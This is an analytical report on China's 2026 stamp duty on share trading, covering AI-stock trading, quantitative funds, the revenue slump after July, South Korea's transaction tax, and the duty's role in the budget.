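A-share trading value for January to August rose by 178.3 trillion yuan from 2025 to 2026, reaching 427 trillion. Dividing this increase between AI stocks and the rest requires the AI share of trading in both years. Goldman's 57% can be used for 2026, although it describes the market in October, after the boom. The accounts of Goldman's report give no figure for 2025, so the table below uses three assumed shares for that year, with trading in trillions of yuan.

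| Assumed AI share of trading in 2025 | AI trading, 2025 | AI trading, 2026 | Growth in other trading | AI share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 142 | 243 | 72% | 57% |
| 45% | 112 | 243 | 34% | 74% |
| 31% | 77 | 243 | 7% | 93% |

The top row assumes that AI's share of trading did not change. The bottom row assumes that AI companies made up 20% of market value, as in 2024, and that their shares changed hands 1.8 times as often as others, as they did in October 2026. The middle row uses the same turnover ratio but a market-value share of 31%, halfway between 20% and 42%. In that row, AI stocks account for about 131 trillion yuan of the extra trading, and stamp duty on that at 0.05% comes to about 66 billion yuan.

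Under Goldman's definition, AI stocks would account for less than half of the increase only if their share of trading was above 62% in 2025 and then fell. That is unlikely, because their share of market value roughly doubled between 2024 and October 2026. AI's exact share of the increase is much less certain. If AI stocks averaged 50% of trading during the eight months of 2026 instead of 57%, the middle row's result drops from 74% to 57%.

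The definition makes an even bigger difference. If only 58% of the trading in these companies was about AI, in line with the share of revenue that Goldman's 50 favourites earn from it, the middle estimate falls to 43%. The adjustment is crude, since investors may buy a company entirely for the smaller part of its business, but it shows that calling the trading "mostly AI" depends on counting companies that do many other things.

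In the middle row, trading in other stocks also grew by about a third. AI could have contributed indirectly, for instance if investors used their profits from chip shares to buy shares in other companies. Low interest rates on savings and credit are at least as likely to be the cause.

Stamp duty also misses some trading that was clearly about technology, because ETF trades are exempt. Investors put a net 68 billion yuan into funds tracking the STAR 50 in July and August 2026, according to *集成电路净利增6.6倍、中期分红6330亿元* (黄, 2026).

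Daily trading values for each stock would show how much of the trading was in AI. The calculation would use the same list of AI companies for January–August of both years, weight each company's trading by the share of its revenue that comes from AI, and add up the results. Sector totals for May and June 2026 would be a quicker check on whether 57% was typical of the boom. Explaining why people traded more would require account records showing where new investors' money came from and which shares they bought first.

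## Who was trading, and who paid the tax?

Individual investors probably paid most of the stamp duty on share sales in 2026. They account for 60–70% of daily A-share trading but own only 30–39% of the market by value, according to 虎嗅网's *幻方一个月跌22%，中国量化从“印钞机”到集体回撤* (2026), which gives no source for either range. At that share of trading, they would have paid about 130–151 billion of the 216.0 billion yuan raised from January to August.

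Individuals have about 250 million share accounts, according to the commentator Pi Haizhou in 金融界's *皮海洲：A股市场需对中小投资者“友好”一些* (2026). The duty therefore averaged roughly 520–600 yuan per account over the eight months. The amount varied widely between accounts, because some never trade and others trade every day.

### Ownership and trading

The Chinese state and parent companies hold big stakes in listed companies but seldom sell them, so they can own a large part of the market and pay almost no duty. Foreign investors, by contrast, account for a larger share of trading than of ownership. They owned about 3.54 trillion yuan of mainland shares, or 3% of the market, at the end of September 2025, according to *Brisk trading activity on Chinese stock exchanges last year* (2026), a review from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

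The Shanghai Stock Exchange reported 8.82 trillion yuan of share trading from 27 April to 8 May 2026, and 1.14 trillion yuan of trading by investors using the Hong Kong link. Totals for the link normally add purchases and sales together, while the market total counts each trade once, so the link's figure has to be halved:

(1.14 trillion ÷ 2) ÷ 8.82 trillion = 6.4%

The same calculation gives 7.2% for the exchange's figures from late February and 6.4% for those from early July. It covers only Shanghai and leaves out foreign institutions that trade through mainland accounts.

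| Group | Share of ownership | Share of trading |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 30–39% | 60–70% |
| Foreign investors | About 3% | 6–7% |
| Domestic institutions and companies | 58–67% | 23–34% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two. It includes mutual funds, insurers, pension funds, brokers trading for themselves and most quantitative funds, which trade using computer algorithms.

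The figures come from different dates and sources, and they don't show how much of the 82% rise in revenue each group contributed. BOFIT attributes part of the growth in trading in 2025 to institutions, after officials urged state insurers and pension funds to buy more shares. It attributes another part to households looking for better returns than bank deposits.

### Why frequent traders pay most

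An investor's yearly bill depends on how many times they sell. Take a portfolio worth 100,000 yuan whose owner sells everything once a month and buys other shares with the proceeds. If its value stays the same, the duty for the year is:

12 × 0.05% × 100,000 yuan = 600 yuan, or 0.6% of the portfolio

An owner who does this 100 times a year pays 5,000 yuan, or 5%. The table adds two kinds of quantitative fund. Public funds are open to anyone, while private funds take money only from wealthier investors and institutions. The figures for both use the broker CITIC Securities' estimates of how often the funds replace their holdings, reported in 界面新闻's *A股市场波动加大 3.3万亿量化资金之辩* (2026).

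| Investor | Times replaced per year | Duty as a share of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term holder | 0 | 0% |
| Public quantitative fund | 6 | 0.3% |
| Monthly trader | 12 | 0.6% |
| Private quantitative fund | 40 | 2% |
| Very active trader | 100 | 5% |

Investors on the mainland exchanges may not sell a share on the day they buy it. This applies to quantitative funds too, as a committee of China's fund industry association explained in 第一财经's *科技股大跌是因为“量化砸盘”？* (2026). An investor can sell yesterday's shares and buy new ones on the same day, so the whole portfolio can turn over at most about once a day. Over a year of roughly 240 trading days, the duty would come to at most about 12% of the portfolio's value.

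Even 2% a year in duty is a significant cost for a professional fund. Index-enhanced funds, which try to do slightly better than a share index, beat their indexes by an average of 3.11 percentage points in the first half of 2026, down from 14.17 points a year earlier. A fund that replaced its holdings 40 times a year would have paid about 1 percentage point in duty over those six months.

### Do quantitative funds pay 30% of the tax?

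Cailian Press reported in September 2026 that quantitative funds account for more than 30% of share trading and of the stamp duty. It credited the figure only to "relevant estimates".

Similar numbers had been circulating since at least early July. On 9 July a columnist put the funds' share at about 30% of daily trading without giving a source (郭, 2026, *量化私募上半年增长超万亿元，A股散户投资者如何战胜量化？*). A few days later, 21世纪经济报道's *2025年45家百亿量化私募全部赚钱* (2026) cited a Nanjing University team led by An Tongliang, which said private quantitative funds held about 3% of the market's tradable value but did 30–40% of daily trading, and more than half of the trading in small companies. The figure for the funds' size came from an unnamed data platform, but the source of the trading share is unclear. The economist Ren Zeping repeated the 30–40% figure on social media the next day, according to 金融界.

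Journalists who looked into the figure found little evidence for it. 第一财经's *“未解之谜”笼罩下的争议量化* (2026) reported that the industry had no agreed number, though one leading fund manager guessed about 30%. Dayan Capital, itself a quantitative fund manager, gave the best-supported estimate. It told 界面新闻 that it had calculated about 30% from custody data (the records of firms that hold assets for funds), but the calculation is not public.

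CITIC's estimates allow a rough check. At the end of March 2026, private quantitative funds managed about 2.8 trillion yuan, of which nearly 1.5 trillion was in share strategies, and public ones managed about 0.47 trillion. Multiplying each amount by the number of times the funds replace their holdings gives their yearly sales:

(1.5 trillion × 40) + (0.47 trillion × 6) = about 63 trillion yuan

If trading continued at its January-to-August pace, the whole market would trade about 640 trillion yuan in a year, and the funds would account for about 10% of that. If all 2.8 trillion yuan of private money were invested in shares, the figure would be 18%. For it to reach 30%, the 1.5 trillion yuan in private share strategies would have to turn over about 126 times a year, three times CITIC's estimate.

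Several things could explain the gap. Adding the funds' purchases to their sales, but dividing by a market total that counts each trade once, would double the 18% to 36%. The 30% may also cover more than funds, since the fund association's committee said that foreign firms, brokers' own trading desks and some individuals also trade quantitatively. An employee of a large fund manager told 界面新闻 that people overestimate the funds' share because they count every investor who uses software to place orders. CITIC's turnover figure could also be too low.

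The 30% estimate for quantitative funds is also hard to reconcile with other groups' shares of trading. If individuals do 60–70% of trading and foreigners 6–7%, little or nothing would be left for all other domestic institutions. The funds alone more plausibly do around 10–18%, while 30% may be right for all algorithmic trading. At 10–18%, the funds' trading would account for about 21–39 billion yuan in tax over the eight months, compared with 65 billion at 30%.

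If the 30% share of trading is correct, the funds also pay about 30% of the tax, because the tax is charged on sales and a fund that constantly replaces its holdings sells nearly as much as it buys.

### Borrowed money and new accounts

Borrowing from a broker lets an investor trade more shares with the same savings. Someone with 100,000 yuan who borrows another 50,000 can buy 150,000 yuan of shares, and pays 75 yuan in duty instead of 50 when they sell. The loan also magnifies losses. If the shares fall by 10%, the investor loses 15,000 yuan, which is 15% of their own money. If the losses grow large enough, the broker can sell the shares to recover its loan, and that sale also incurs the duty.

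陈 reported that the margin balance, the money and shares that investors have borrowed and not yet returned, averaged 2.88 trillion yuan in May 2026, 59% more than a year earlier. It was 3.03 trillion on 1 July, just before technology shares slumped, and had fallen to 2.72 trillion by 20 July, according to 界面新闻. Much of the borrowed money went into technology hardware. In one week that spring, margin traders bought 86.8 billion yuan more shares than they sold, with electronics among their main purchases, according to Sinolink Securities' *市场热度快速回升，两融加速回流* (2026).

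Borrowing explains only part of the boom. BOFIT put margin trades at just over 10% of trading in 2025 and found that this share had not risen much. If the share was similar in 2026, borrowers directly accounted for about a tenth of the increase in trading. They may have had a larger indirect effect by moving prices and so influencing other investors.

New investors also opened 17.3 million accounts from January to May 2026, up 58% from a year earlier, including 2.77 million in May. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Cailian Press that the higher tax revenue came mainly from more frequent trading with money already in the market, rather than from these newcomers. In support, Chen pointed out that tax revenue had grown much faster than account openings.

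That comparison is weak because it sets growth in the number of newcomers against growth in everyone's trading. But other figures support the conclusion. The 17.3 million new accounts added only about 7% to the total. For them alone to double individuals' trading, the average new account would have had to trade more than ten times as much as the average existing one. Fewer accounts were also opened in May than the January to April average of 3.6 million a month, although daily trading was 36% higher in May than in April.

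The new money was also small compared with trading. The broker Guosen Securities estimated that margin loans, certain mutual funds and insurers brought in about 750 billion yuan from January to May, according to 陈. That is less than a third of an average day's trading in 2026, so the same money must have changed hands many times.

### Commissions and brokers' profits

Buying and later selling 100,000 yuan of shares costs 50 yuan in duty. A broker that charges 0.025% on both trades also earns 50 yuan. At the 0.3% maximum in CICC's list of charges, the commission would be 600 yuan, 12 times the duty.

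China's 42 listed brokers made a combined net profit of 155.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 49%, on revenue of 363.8 billion yuan, up 44% (Zhou, 2026, *China's Listed Brokers Post Average 49% Jump in First-Half Profit*). The stamp duty raised 154.9 billion yuan in the same six months, and grew about twice as fast as the brokers' profit.

Commission was only one reason for the brokers' higher profits. Sun Ting, an analyst at Soochow Securities, mainly credited wealth management, investment banking and investments in technology companies. Caixin's *Listed China Brokerages’ Profits Surge Nearly 50% on Tech Rally* (2026) also cited technology investments. The gains were uneven. Five firms earned half of the total profit, while revenue at the smaller Hongta Securities fell 14% in a half-year when market trading almost doubled.

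### How individual investors fared

The Nanjing University team said that in 2025 all 45 of the large private quantitative fund managers it examined made money, with an average return of 37.6%, while individual investors lost an average of 21,000 yuan each. 21世纪经济报道 noted that the loss figure was based on "incomplete statistics".

An average loss of 21,000 yuan for all individuals is hard to believe. Across 250 million accounts, it would total 5.25 trillion yuan, or roughly 15% of everything individuals own in the market, in a year when the CSI 300 rose 18%. The figure could be true of a smaller group of active traders. Even then, quantitative funds could not have taken most of the money. Private managers with more than 5 billion yuan each had about 1.45 trillion yuan under management at the end of 2025, according to 第一财经, and a 37.6% return on that is only about 0.5 trillion.

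Tian told 第一财经 that quantitative funds gain an unfair advantage from their speed and their ability to sell shares they already hold while buying more. The fund association's committee replied to such complaints that every investor may buy and sell this way. Both points can be right, since a fund that holds thousands of different shares can do so far more often than someone who owns three. Jiao Bing, a researcher at the fund adviser Geshang, said the funds profit from pricing errors that individuals create when they chase rising shares and sell in a panic.

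Share prices give a better idea of how ordinary investors did in 2026, although they don't show who owned which shares. 界面新闻 calculated that from the start of the year to 20 July, the STAR 50 gained 27.9%, but 80% of mainland-listed shares fell and the median share lost 20.2%. An investor who didn't own the few big technology winners could easily have lost money.

People who bought the winning shares late also did badly. Between 1 and 20 July, 185 shares fell by more than half from their highs and another 1,259 fell by 30–50%. Quantitative funds also lost money. According to 虎嗅网, most of the funds whose results were published by High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, lost more than 20% in July.

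## How fast does the revenue fall when trading cools?

Monthly revenue from China's stamp duty on share sales fell by 62% in three months, from 31.5 billion yuan in July 2026 to 12.0 billion in October. Average daily trading fell by 40% over the same period. A week-long holiday and the timing of payments account for the rest of the drop.

The decline looked milder in the year-to-date figures than in the monthly ones. Revenue for the first ten months was 251.1 billion yuan, still 54.1% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Finance's November release, 财政部 (2026). Growth had been 65.1% after nine months and 82% after eight. But September's revenue of 23.1 billion yuan was already about 12% lower than a year earlier. October's was 33.7% lower than a year earlier, according to 中财网's *10月证券交易印花税120亿触底 下滑34%逼近两年低点 这个数据如何看？* (2026). It was the lowest monthly revenue in nearly two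 years, apart from June 2025.

### The sell-off

Technology shares fell about three times as far as the main Shanghai index. *11月A股新开户数环比回升，机构新开户创年内单月新高* (黄, 2026) gives the changes up to the low on 26 November and in the rebound after it. The last column combines the two.

| Index | 1 July to 26 November | 27 November to 3 December | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Composite | −15.1% | +5.4% | −11% |
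| Shenzhen Component | −37.8% | +9.4% | −32% |
| ChiNext | −49.6% | +12.5% | −43% |
| STAR Composite (all of Shanghai's technology board) | −48.3% | +20.3% | −38% |

The steepest falls came in July and October. The CSI 300 lost 9.6% in July, its worst month since January 2016, according to International Business Times' *China's AI IPOs Fail To Lift A Slumping Stock Market* (2026). It lost another 8.5% in October and ended that month with a record 12 straight weekly declines, according to EconoTimes' *China’s CSI 300 Posts Record 12-Week Losing Streak in October* (2026). ChiNext dropped 23% in October. It closed the month at 2,413.63, which was 45% below its June high of 4,380.41, according to 中金在线's *A股10月收官* (2026).

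*China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026) reports that the STAR 50 rose about 75% between April and June. The index then fell nearly 40% by mid-October, losing almost all of that gain. The article dates the peak to 30 June, while International Business Times puts it in mid-July.

Analysts mainly blamed doubts about whether AI companies would ever earn back what they had invested. At its peak the STAR 50 traded at more than 80 times its companies' forecast profits, so investors had a lot to lose if the forecasts were too high. By late October it still traded at about 100 times past profits, down from nearly 250, according to ChinaTechNews. Analysts had also begun to cut their profit forecasts for Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *China’s Stock Slide Puts Earnings Forecasts Under Pressure* (2026).

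US restrictions added to these doubts, and *Chinese markets lose trillions* (Reed, 2026) lists them alongside the lack of profits. In July the US communications regulator banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, and Unitree's shares lost about half their value after the company listed in August. Washington was also moving to keep Chinese optical parts out of US data centres. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, two of the exporters that had led the rally, fell about 60% from their peaks.

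High interest rates hurt expensive shares in particular. China Economic Review pointed to rising global bond yields in late September, and by late October the yield on ten-year US government bonds was near 5%. Higher yields reduce what a distant profit is worth today. At an interest rate of 4%, 100 yuan due in ten years is worth about 68 yuan now, and at 5% it is worth about 61. Companies that expect most of their profits far in the future therefore lose the most value.

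Some analysts also cited weak demand within China, where retail sales grew only 1.1% in the year to September. But a weak economy should hurt banks too, and several of the largest, including ICBC and China Construction Bank, reached record share prices in October, according to 每日经济新闻's *收评：A股10月收官！双创指数均跌超23% 工商银行等多只红利股本月逆势创新高* (2026). Some makers of computing hardware lost more than half their value that month. This pattern fits investors changing their minds about AI better than investors selling Chinese shares in general, although the median share also fell more than 12%.

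### Why revenue held up in July

In the CSI 300's worst month for a decade, the duty raised more than it had in June: 31.5 billion yuan, compared with 28.7 billion. Daily trading averaged 2.7 trillion yuan, the same as the average for January to August. Some of July's revenue may have come from sales in June, but July's own trading was enough to produce nearly all of it:

2.7 trillion yuan × 23 trading days × 0.05% = about 31.1 billion yuan

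Sellers owe the duty even on a loss, so panic selling raises revenue like any other selling. If share prices fall by 10% but investors sell 25% more shares, trading value and revenue both rise by 12.5%:

0.90 × 1.25 = 1.125

Selling can't keep the revenue up for long. An investor who sells everything and leaves the market pays the duty only once. Those who stay have less money to trade with, and each share they sell brings in less tax because its price is lower.

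Investors who had to repay loans added little revenue directly. Money borrowed to buy shares fell by 408 billion yuan in July, from almost 3.0 trillion to 2.59 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *11月收官！A股当月深“V” 9只股翻倍* (2026). Even if borrowers had raised all of that by selling shares, they would have paid about 0.2 billion yuan in duty. Nearly all of July's revenue must have come from other sales, including those of investors who kept switching between shares.

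### The South Korean case

South Korea seems to offer a more extreme example. Revenue from its securities transaction tax reportedly rose 401% in July 2026, during a global sell-off in chip shares. Xinhua's *S. Korea's July tax revenue grows on surging stock trades, VAT inflows* (2026) gives the increase as 1.1 trillion won. If both figures are right, revenue rose from about 0.27 trillion won to 1.37 trillion.

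However, the July revenue reflected trading in June, before the worst of the sell-off. Xinhua attributes the increase to June's trading value, which rose 232.4% from a year earlier to 2,087.2 trillion won, or roughly 100 trillion won a day. In July, daily trading averaged only 66.3 trillion won, still more than twice the level of July 2025, according to 김 (2026) in *7월 증시 일평균 거래대금 66조원···증권주, 하반기 고배당 매력 부각*.

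South Korea had also raised its tax rate at the start of 2026, from zero to 0.05% on KOSPI, the country's main share market, and from 0.15% to 0.20% on KOSDAQ, its market for smaller companies. Sales on KOSPI had therefore raised nothing under this tax in 2025. 뉴스토마토's *올해 상반기 국세수입 223조…'증시 활황'에 33조 더 걷혔다* (2026) attributes a similar jump in June partly to the return to an earlier, higher rate. The tax raised 1.4 trillion won that month, according to 서울신문's *6월 증권거래세, 전년보다 1조 더 걷혔다… 누적세수 223조* (2026).

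A 401% increase means that revenue was 5.0 times as high as a year earlier. Trading value was 3.3 times as high, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the new rates and for changes in where people traded:

5.0 ÷ 3.3 = 1.5

Revenue from a separate tax for rural development is a better indicator of trading, because the government left that tax's rate on KOSPI share sales at 0.15%. This revenue rose by 2.0 trillion won in July.

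South Korea's revenue gains later shrank. Higher trading and the restored rate were still lifting the transaction tax in September, according to 서울신문's *9월 법인세 187.6% 급증… 1~9월 총 수입 385조* (2026). In October the two taxes together raised only 0.3 trillion won more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's Oct tax revenue grows in double digits* (2026), compared with 3.1 trillion more in July. China's July revenue is better evidence that a tax on share sales can hold up in a falling market, because China's rate had not changed and trading in July itself was large enough to explain the revenue.

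### What happened in October

In China, trading slowed in each month after July. The trading figures below come from 中财网, and the account figures from 黄.

| Month in 2026 | Average daily trading (trillion yuan) | Duty received (billion yuan) | Change from a year earlier | New accounts (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 2.70 | 31.5 | +109% | 2.66 |
| August | 2.22 | 29.6 | +18% | 2.40 |
| September | 1.80 | 23.1 | −12% | 1.91 |
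| October | 1.61 | 12.0 | −34% | 1.50 |

Revenue fell by 11.1 billion yuan, or 48%, between September and October. The National Day holiday helped cut the number of trading days from 22 to 17, according to 中财网. At September's pace, those five days would have raised 4.5 billion yuan in duty. The slower pace on the remaining 17 days cost another 1.6 billion.

| Reason for the fall from September to October | Effect on revenue (billion yuan) |
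|---|---|
| Five fewer trading days | −4.5 |
| Less trading per day | −1.6 |
| Timing of payments, and rounding | −5.0 |
| Total | −11.1 |

The timing effect comes from the same lag that distorted August's revenue. September's revenue was about 3.3 billion yuan higher than the tax on that month's sales, and October's was 1.7 billion lower. If the treasury had received the tax on each month's sales within that month, revenue would have fallen 31%, from 19.8 billion yuan in September to 13.7 billion in October.

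Revenue in October 2026 was 6.1 billion yuan lower than in October 2025. Lower trading accounts for about 4.7 billion yuan of the drop, and payment timing probably accounts for the rest. The holiday doesn't explain the drop, because total trading and average daily trading both fell by about 25.5%, so both Octobers must have had the same number of trading days.

中财网 attributes the weak trading to lower prices and fewer shares changing hands. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because prices fell so unevenly. Daily trading value in October was 60% of July's. If the average price of the shares investors traded had fallen by 20%, about as much as the CSI 300 fell from its peak, the number changing hands each day would have fallen by a quarter:

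0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

If the average price had fallen by 40%, as the STAR 50 did, lower prices would explain the whole decline and the number of shares traded would not have changed. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because investors also traded many shares outside technology and average prices in July were already below the peak.

Investors were also borrowing less to buy shares. The margin balance was 2.34 trillion yuan at the end of October, 9% less than a month earlier and 6% less than a year earlier. Investors opened 1.5 million new accounts in October, less than a third of January's 4.9 million, according to 财联社's *11月A股开户显现新特征，机构开户创年内新高，抢先布局了？* (2026). That was fewer than in any month of 2025.

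### The rebound in late November

The Ministry of Finance had not published revenue for November by 5 December. It usually releases each month's figures about three weeks after the month ends.

Trading was weak for much of November. On 17 November, turnover was 1.468 trillion yuan, the sixth-lowest daily total of the year, according to 中金在线's *连续2日不足1.5万亿！A股成交额创年内第六低 融资余额规模再度下降* (2026). Shares jumped on 27 November after China's cabinet signalled more support for the market. By the end of the month, daily trading in Shanghai and Shenzhen was back at 2 trillion yuan, according to 中金在线's *A股11月收官* (2026).

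The rebound was narrow. The STAR 50 gained 22.5% over the whole of November, but the median mainland share lost 2.2%, and only 39% of shares rose. Outstanding loans for buying shares fell by another 201 billion yuan between the end of October and 27 November, to 2.11 trillion, so borrowing had not driven the first day of the recovery.

Investors opened 2.01 million accounts in November, 34% more than in October but 15% fewer than in November 2025. Institutions opened about 16,000 of them, more than in any other month of 2025 or 2026. Yang Chao, a strategist at China Galaxy Securities, told 黄 that many individuals were opening accounts while they waited to see what the market did, and that an institution with a new account might not buy at once. New accounts therefore do not reliably predict how much duty investors will pay in the next month or two.

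### Revenue for the whole of 2026

The duty will probably raise between 275 billion and 293 billion yuan in 2026. November and December together have 44 trading days. The estimates below assume that the rate stays at 0.05%, and the highest also assumes that trading in December recovers to roughly its August level. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

| Assumption for November and December | Revenue in the two months | Revenue in 2026 | Growth from 2025 |
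|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue stays at October's 12.0 a month | 24.0 | 275.1 | 35% |
| Trading stays at October's 1.61 trillion yuan a day | 35.4 | 286.5 | 41% |
| Trading averages 1.61 trillion a day in November and 2.2 trillion in December | 42.2 | 293.3 | 44% |

The middle estimate is the most plausible. The lowest assumes a repeat of a month that had fewer trading days and tax payments than usual, and the highest is right only if the late-November rebound lasts. Some tax on sales in late December will not reach the treasury until January, which could lower any of these totals by a few billion yuan.

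The highest annual total so far is the 275.9 billion yuan that the Ministry of Finance reported for 2022. Matching it would take another 24.8 billion yuan in the last two months of 2026, or average trading of about 1.13 trillion yuan a day. Trading was 30% higher than that even on 17 November, one of the quietest days of the year. A new record is therefore likely despite the slump, even though the rate is half what sellers paid in 2022.

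## How much does the money matter to China's budget?

Stamp duty on share sales supplied about 1.7% of China's tax revenue from January to August 2026, but about 12% of the growth in that revenue. Tax revenue totaled 12.91 trillion yuan, 6.6% more than a year earlier, according to Ministry of Finance figures in 凤凰网. The total for the same months of 2025 was 12.11 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China's fiscal revenue up 0.3% in first 8 months* (2025). The duty accounted for 97.3 billion of the increase of about 800 billion yuan.

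The duty pays for only a small part of China's government spending. The general public budget, China's main budget, which receives taxes, spent 18.15 trillion yuan in the eight months, or about 75 billion a day. The duty raised 216.0 billion yuan, enough to cover roughly three days. Interest on government debt cost 918.8 billion, more than four times as much.

### Why a small tax moved the total

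Each tax's contribution to growth in total tax revenue is its share of revenue a year earlier multiplied by its own growth rate. The duty made up 1.0% of tax revenue in 2025 and grew 82%, so it contributed 0.8 percentage points of the 6.6% total growth. Value-added tax (VAT), which businesses pay on what they sell, made up 39% and grew 5.9%, so it contributed 2.3 points. VAT added only about three times as much to growth in 2026 as the duty did, although it had raised 40 times as much in 2025.

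| Tax, January–August 2026 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth | Increase (billion yuan) | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic VAT | 5,017.9 | 5.9% | 280 | 35% |
| Company income tax | 3,378.6 | 7.3% | 230 | 29% |
| Personal income tax | 1,208.0 | 14.5% | 153 | 19% |
| VAT and consumption tax on imports | 1,325.8 | 12.6% | 148 | 19% |
| Stamp duty on share sales | 216.0 | 82% | 97 | 12% |
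| Deed tax and land value-added tax | 514.7 | −13.9% | −83 | −10% |

The table leaves out the smaller taxes, the domestic consumption tax (which fell) and export tax refunds (which rose). Without the duty, tax revenue would have grown 5.9%. The effect was larger for the central government, which receives all of the duty. It made up 3.1% of the central government's general budget revenue and about a sixth of the growth in that revenue.

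The duty brings in less when trading slows. In September and October together, it raised about 9 billion yuan less than a year earlier. That cut its share of the growth in tax revenue to just under 10% for the first ten months, based on Ministry of Finance totals.

### Land income

Local governments raise money by selling the right to use state-owned land, mostly to property developers. This income fell 28.6% to 1.375 trillion yuan in the first eight months of the year, a loss of about 550 billion yuan. The gain in stamp duty was less than a fifth of that.

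The gain also went to the central government, whereas land income belongs to local governments and goes into a separate fund budget. Some of the duty may still reach the provinces, because the central government passes on much of what it collects. It took in 7.01 trillion yuan in the eight months and spent only 2.82 trillion itself. But cities that have lost land income have no claim on the duty.

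The 550 billion yuan overstates the damage in one respect, because selling land also costs money, for example to compensate the people who have to move. Spending linked to land sales fell by about 495 billion yuan over the same period. Part of that fall came from costs the governments no longer had, and part probably came from projects they could no longer afford. The published totals do not separate the two.

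The property slump reduced tax revenue as well. Buyers of property pay deed tax, and sellers pay land value-added tax on their gains. The two taxes raised 83 billion yuan less than in 2025, which offset most of the increase in stamp duty revenue in the national total.

In Fujian province, the tax gain from the stock market was much smaller than the loss from property taxes. Revenue from the province's share of personal income tax rose 6.7%, or about 0.5 billion yuan, in the first half of 2026, partly because of the stock market, according to 福建省财政厅's *2026年上半年全省财政预算执行情况* (2026). Deed tax fell 26.9% and land value-added tax fell 17.9%, a combined loss of about 3.7 billion yuan. Local tax revenue still grew 7.4%, mainly because of VAT and higher profits at companies such as the battery maker CATL.

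### Personal income tax on shares

Most people who made money on A-shares in 2026 paid no income tax on their gains, because China has exempted individuals' gains on ordinary listed shares since 1994. According to Xinhua's *规范完善政策 限售股解禁后的送转股将征收个税* (2026), it has charged 20% since 2010 on gains from restricted shares, which founders and early investors acquire before a company lists and may not sell for a set period. A founder whose shares cost almost nothing therefore pays nearly 400 times as much income tax as stamp duty on the same sale.

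Personal income tax revenue from restricted shares rose 97.6% in the first half of 2026, and revenue from interest and dividends rose 15.2%, as 袁 reported in *开局起步“十五五”丨国家税务总局：上半年个税收入达9000亿元，年收入前10%个人缴纳个税占总量九成* (2026). Wang Shiyu, chief auditor of the State Taxation Administration, said capital income supplied nearly half of the growth in personal income tax. The tax raised 898.2 billion yuan in those six months, about 104 billion more than a year earlier, so capital income would account for roughly 50 billion of the increase.

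That figure may somewhat overstate the stock market's effect, because capital income includes interest and sales of stakes in unlisted companies. But Huang Lixin, who heads the tax administration's research institute, had credited nearly half of the growth from January to May directly to the active market. 陈 (2026), in *前5个月个税同比增长12%，资本市场活跃贡献近半增量*, lists the less obvious channels Huang described. Many companies hold their founders' and employees' shares through partnerships, and the partners' income tax rose 14.1% as they sold. More employees also exercised share awards, and income tax paid by the finance industry rose 23.5%.

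Large shareholders had been able to avoid part of the tax on restricted shares. Suppose an owner had 1 million of them, worth 30 yuan each, and after the ban on selling ended, the company issued two free bonus shares for each one. The price would drop to about 10 yuan. The owner would still have shares worth 30 million yuan, but the tax would apply only to the original million, now worth 10 million. On 28 August the government extended the tax to such bonus shares, but only those issued from then on, so the change added almost nothing to revenue in the first eight months.

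By then the growth had already slowed. Tax on restricted shares was up 59.7% for January to August, according to 李 (2026), in *前8个月税务部门征收税收收入同比增长5.9%*.

### Why income tax jumped in October

Personal income tax revenue grew 22.9% in the first ten months of 2026, up from 14.5% in the first eight, even though share trading was shrinking. This happened because China changed how it taxes offshore trusts, in which wealthy people place assets under the control of a trustee abroad.

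In July the Ministry of Finance and the tax administration gave people with income from these trusts 90 days to declare it and pay the tax without a late-payment surcharge. They declared more than 160 billion yuan of tax, of which over 120 billion reached the treasury in October (陈, 2026, *今年前10个月个税收入预计超去年全年，原因揭秘！*). The October trust payments alone exceeded the eight-month increase in stamp duty.

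Personal income tax revenue in October was 296.4 billion yuan, up 89.6%, according to 第一财经's *1.64万亿元！前10月个税收入超去年全年* (2026). Two analysts in 东方财富网's *今年前10个月个税同比增长近23%，高增还能维持多久？* (2026) calculated that growth was 12.8% without 120 billion yuan of trust money. One of them, Zhang Yu of Huachuang Securities, estimated that dividends, stake sales and restricted shares together make up about 20% of all personal income tax, and expected the market-related part to weaken along with trading.

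Total tax revenue in September and October was only about 120 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, and it would hardly have grown without the trust money. Much of that money covered tax owed from earlier years and will not recur, according to 中国经济网's *中经评论：个税收入何以实现高增长* (2026).

### Company tax and VAT

Tax from the securities industry rose 65.6% in the first eight months of the year, while tax from insurers rose 14.6% and from other financial firms 18.5%, according to 第一财经's *专家：三方面因素使前8月税收增速略高于GDP增速* (2026). The published figures do not show whether the securities total includes the stamp duty that ChinaClear withholds. If it does, adding stamp duty to that total would count the same money twice.

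Brokers' profits give another estimate of the effect. The 42 listed brokers made about 51 billion yuan more profit after tax in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. They would have paid about 17 billion more in company tax at the standard rate of 25%. Their revenue rose by about 111 billion, and VAT on financial services is 6%, so they paid at most about 7 billion more in VAT. Much of their revenue came from investments and other business, so heavier trading did not account for all of the extra tax.

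Companies outside finance also made money on shares, and Huang said this raised the tax they paid, but did not give an amount. Company income tax revenue grew only 3.9% in the first half, then about 20% in July and August. Many companies pay tax each July on their profits from April to June, when the rally was strongest, so gains on shares may have contributed. The Ministry of Finance attributed the increase more broadly to faster growth in company profits, according to 证券时报's *前8月财政收入超15万亿元！证券交易印花税增长82%*. The ministry said VAT revenue grew because industry and services expanded and factory prices rose, and did not mention shares.

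The next table puts the routes side by side for the first half of 2026, the latest period with figures for most of them.

| Route into tax revenue | Increase (billion yuan) | How firm is the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp duty on share sales | 76 | Measured |
| Personal income tax on capital | About 50 | Based on an official estimate |
| Company tax from listed brokers | Up to 17 | Calculated from profits |
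| VAT from listed brokers | Up to 7 | Calculated from revenue |
| Tax on other companies' share gains | Unknown | Officials gave no amount |

The four amounts add up to about 150 billion yuan, or 30% of the growth in all tax revenue in those six months. Without them, tax revenue would have grown about 3.7% instead of 5.3%. Only half of the 150 billion is a measured effect of share trading.

### Did the stock market hide a weak budget?

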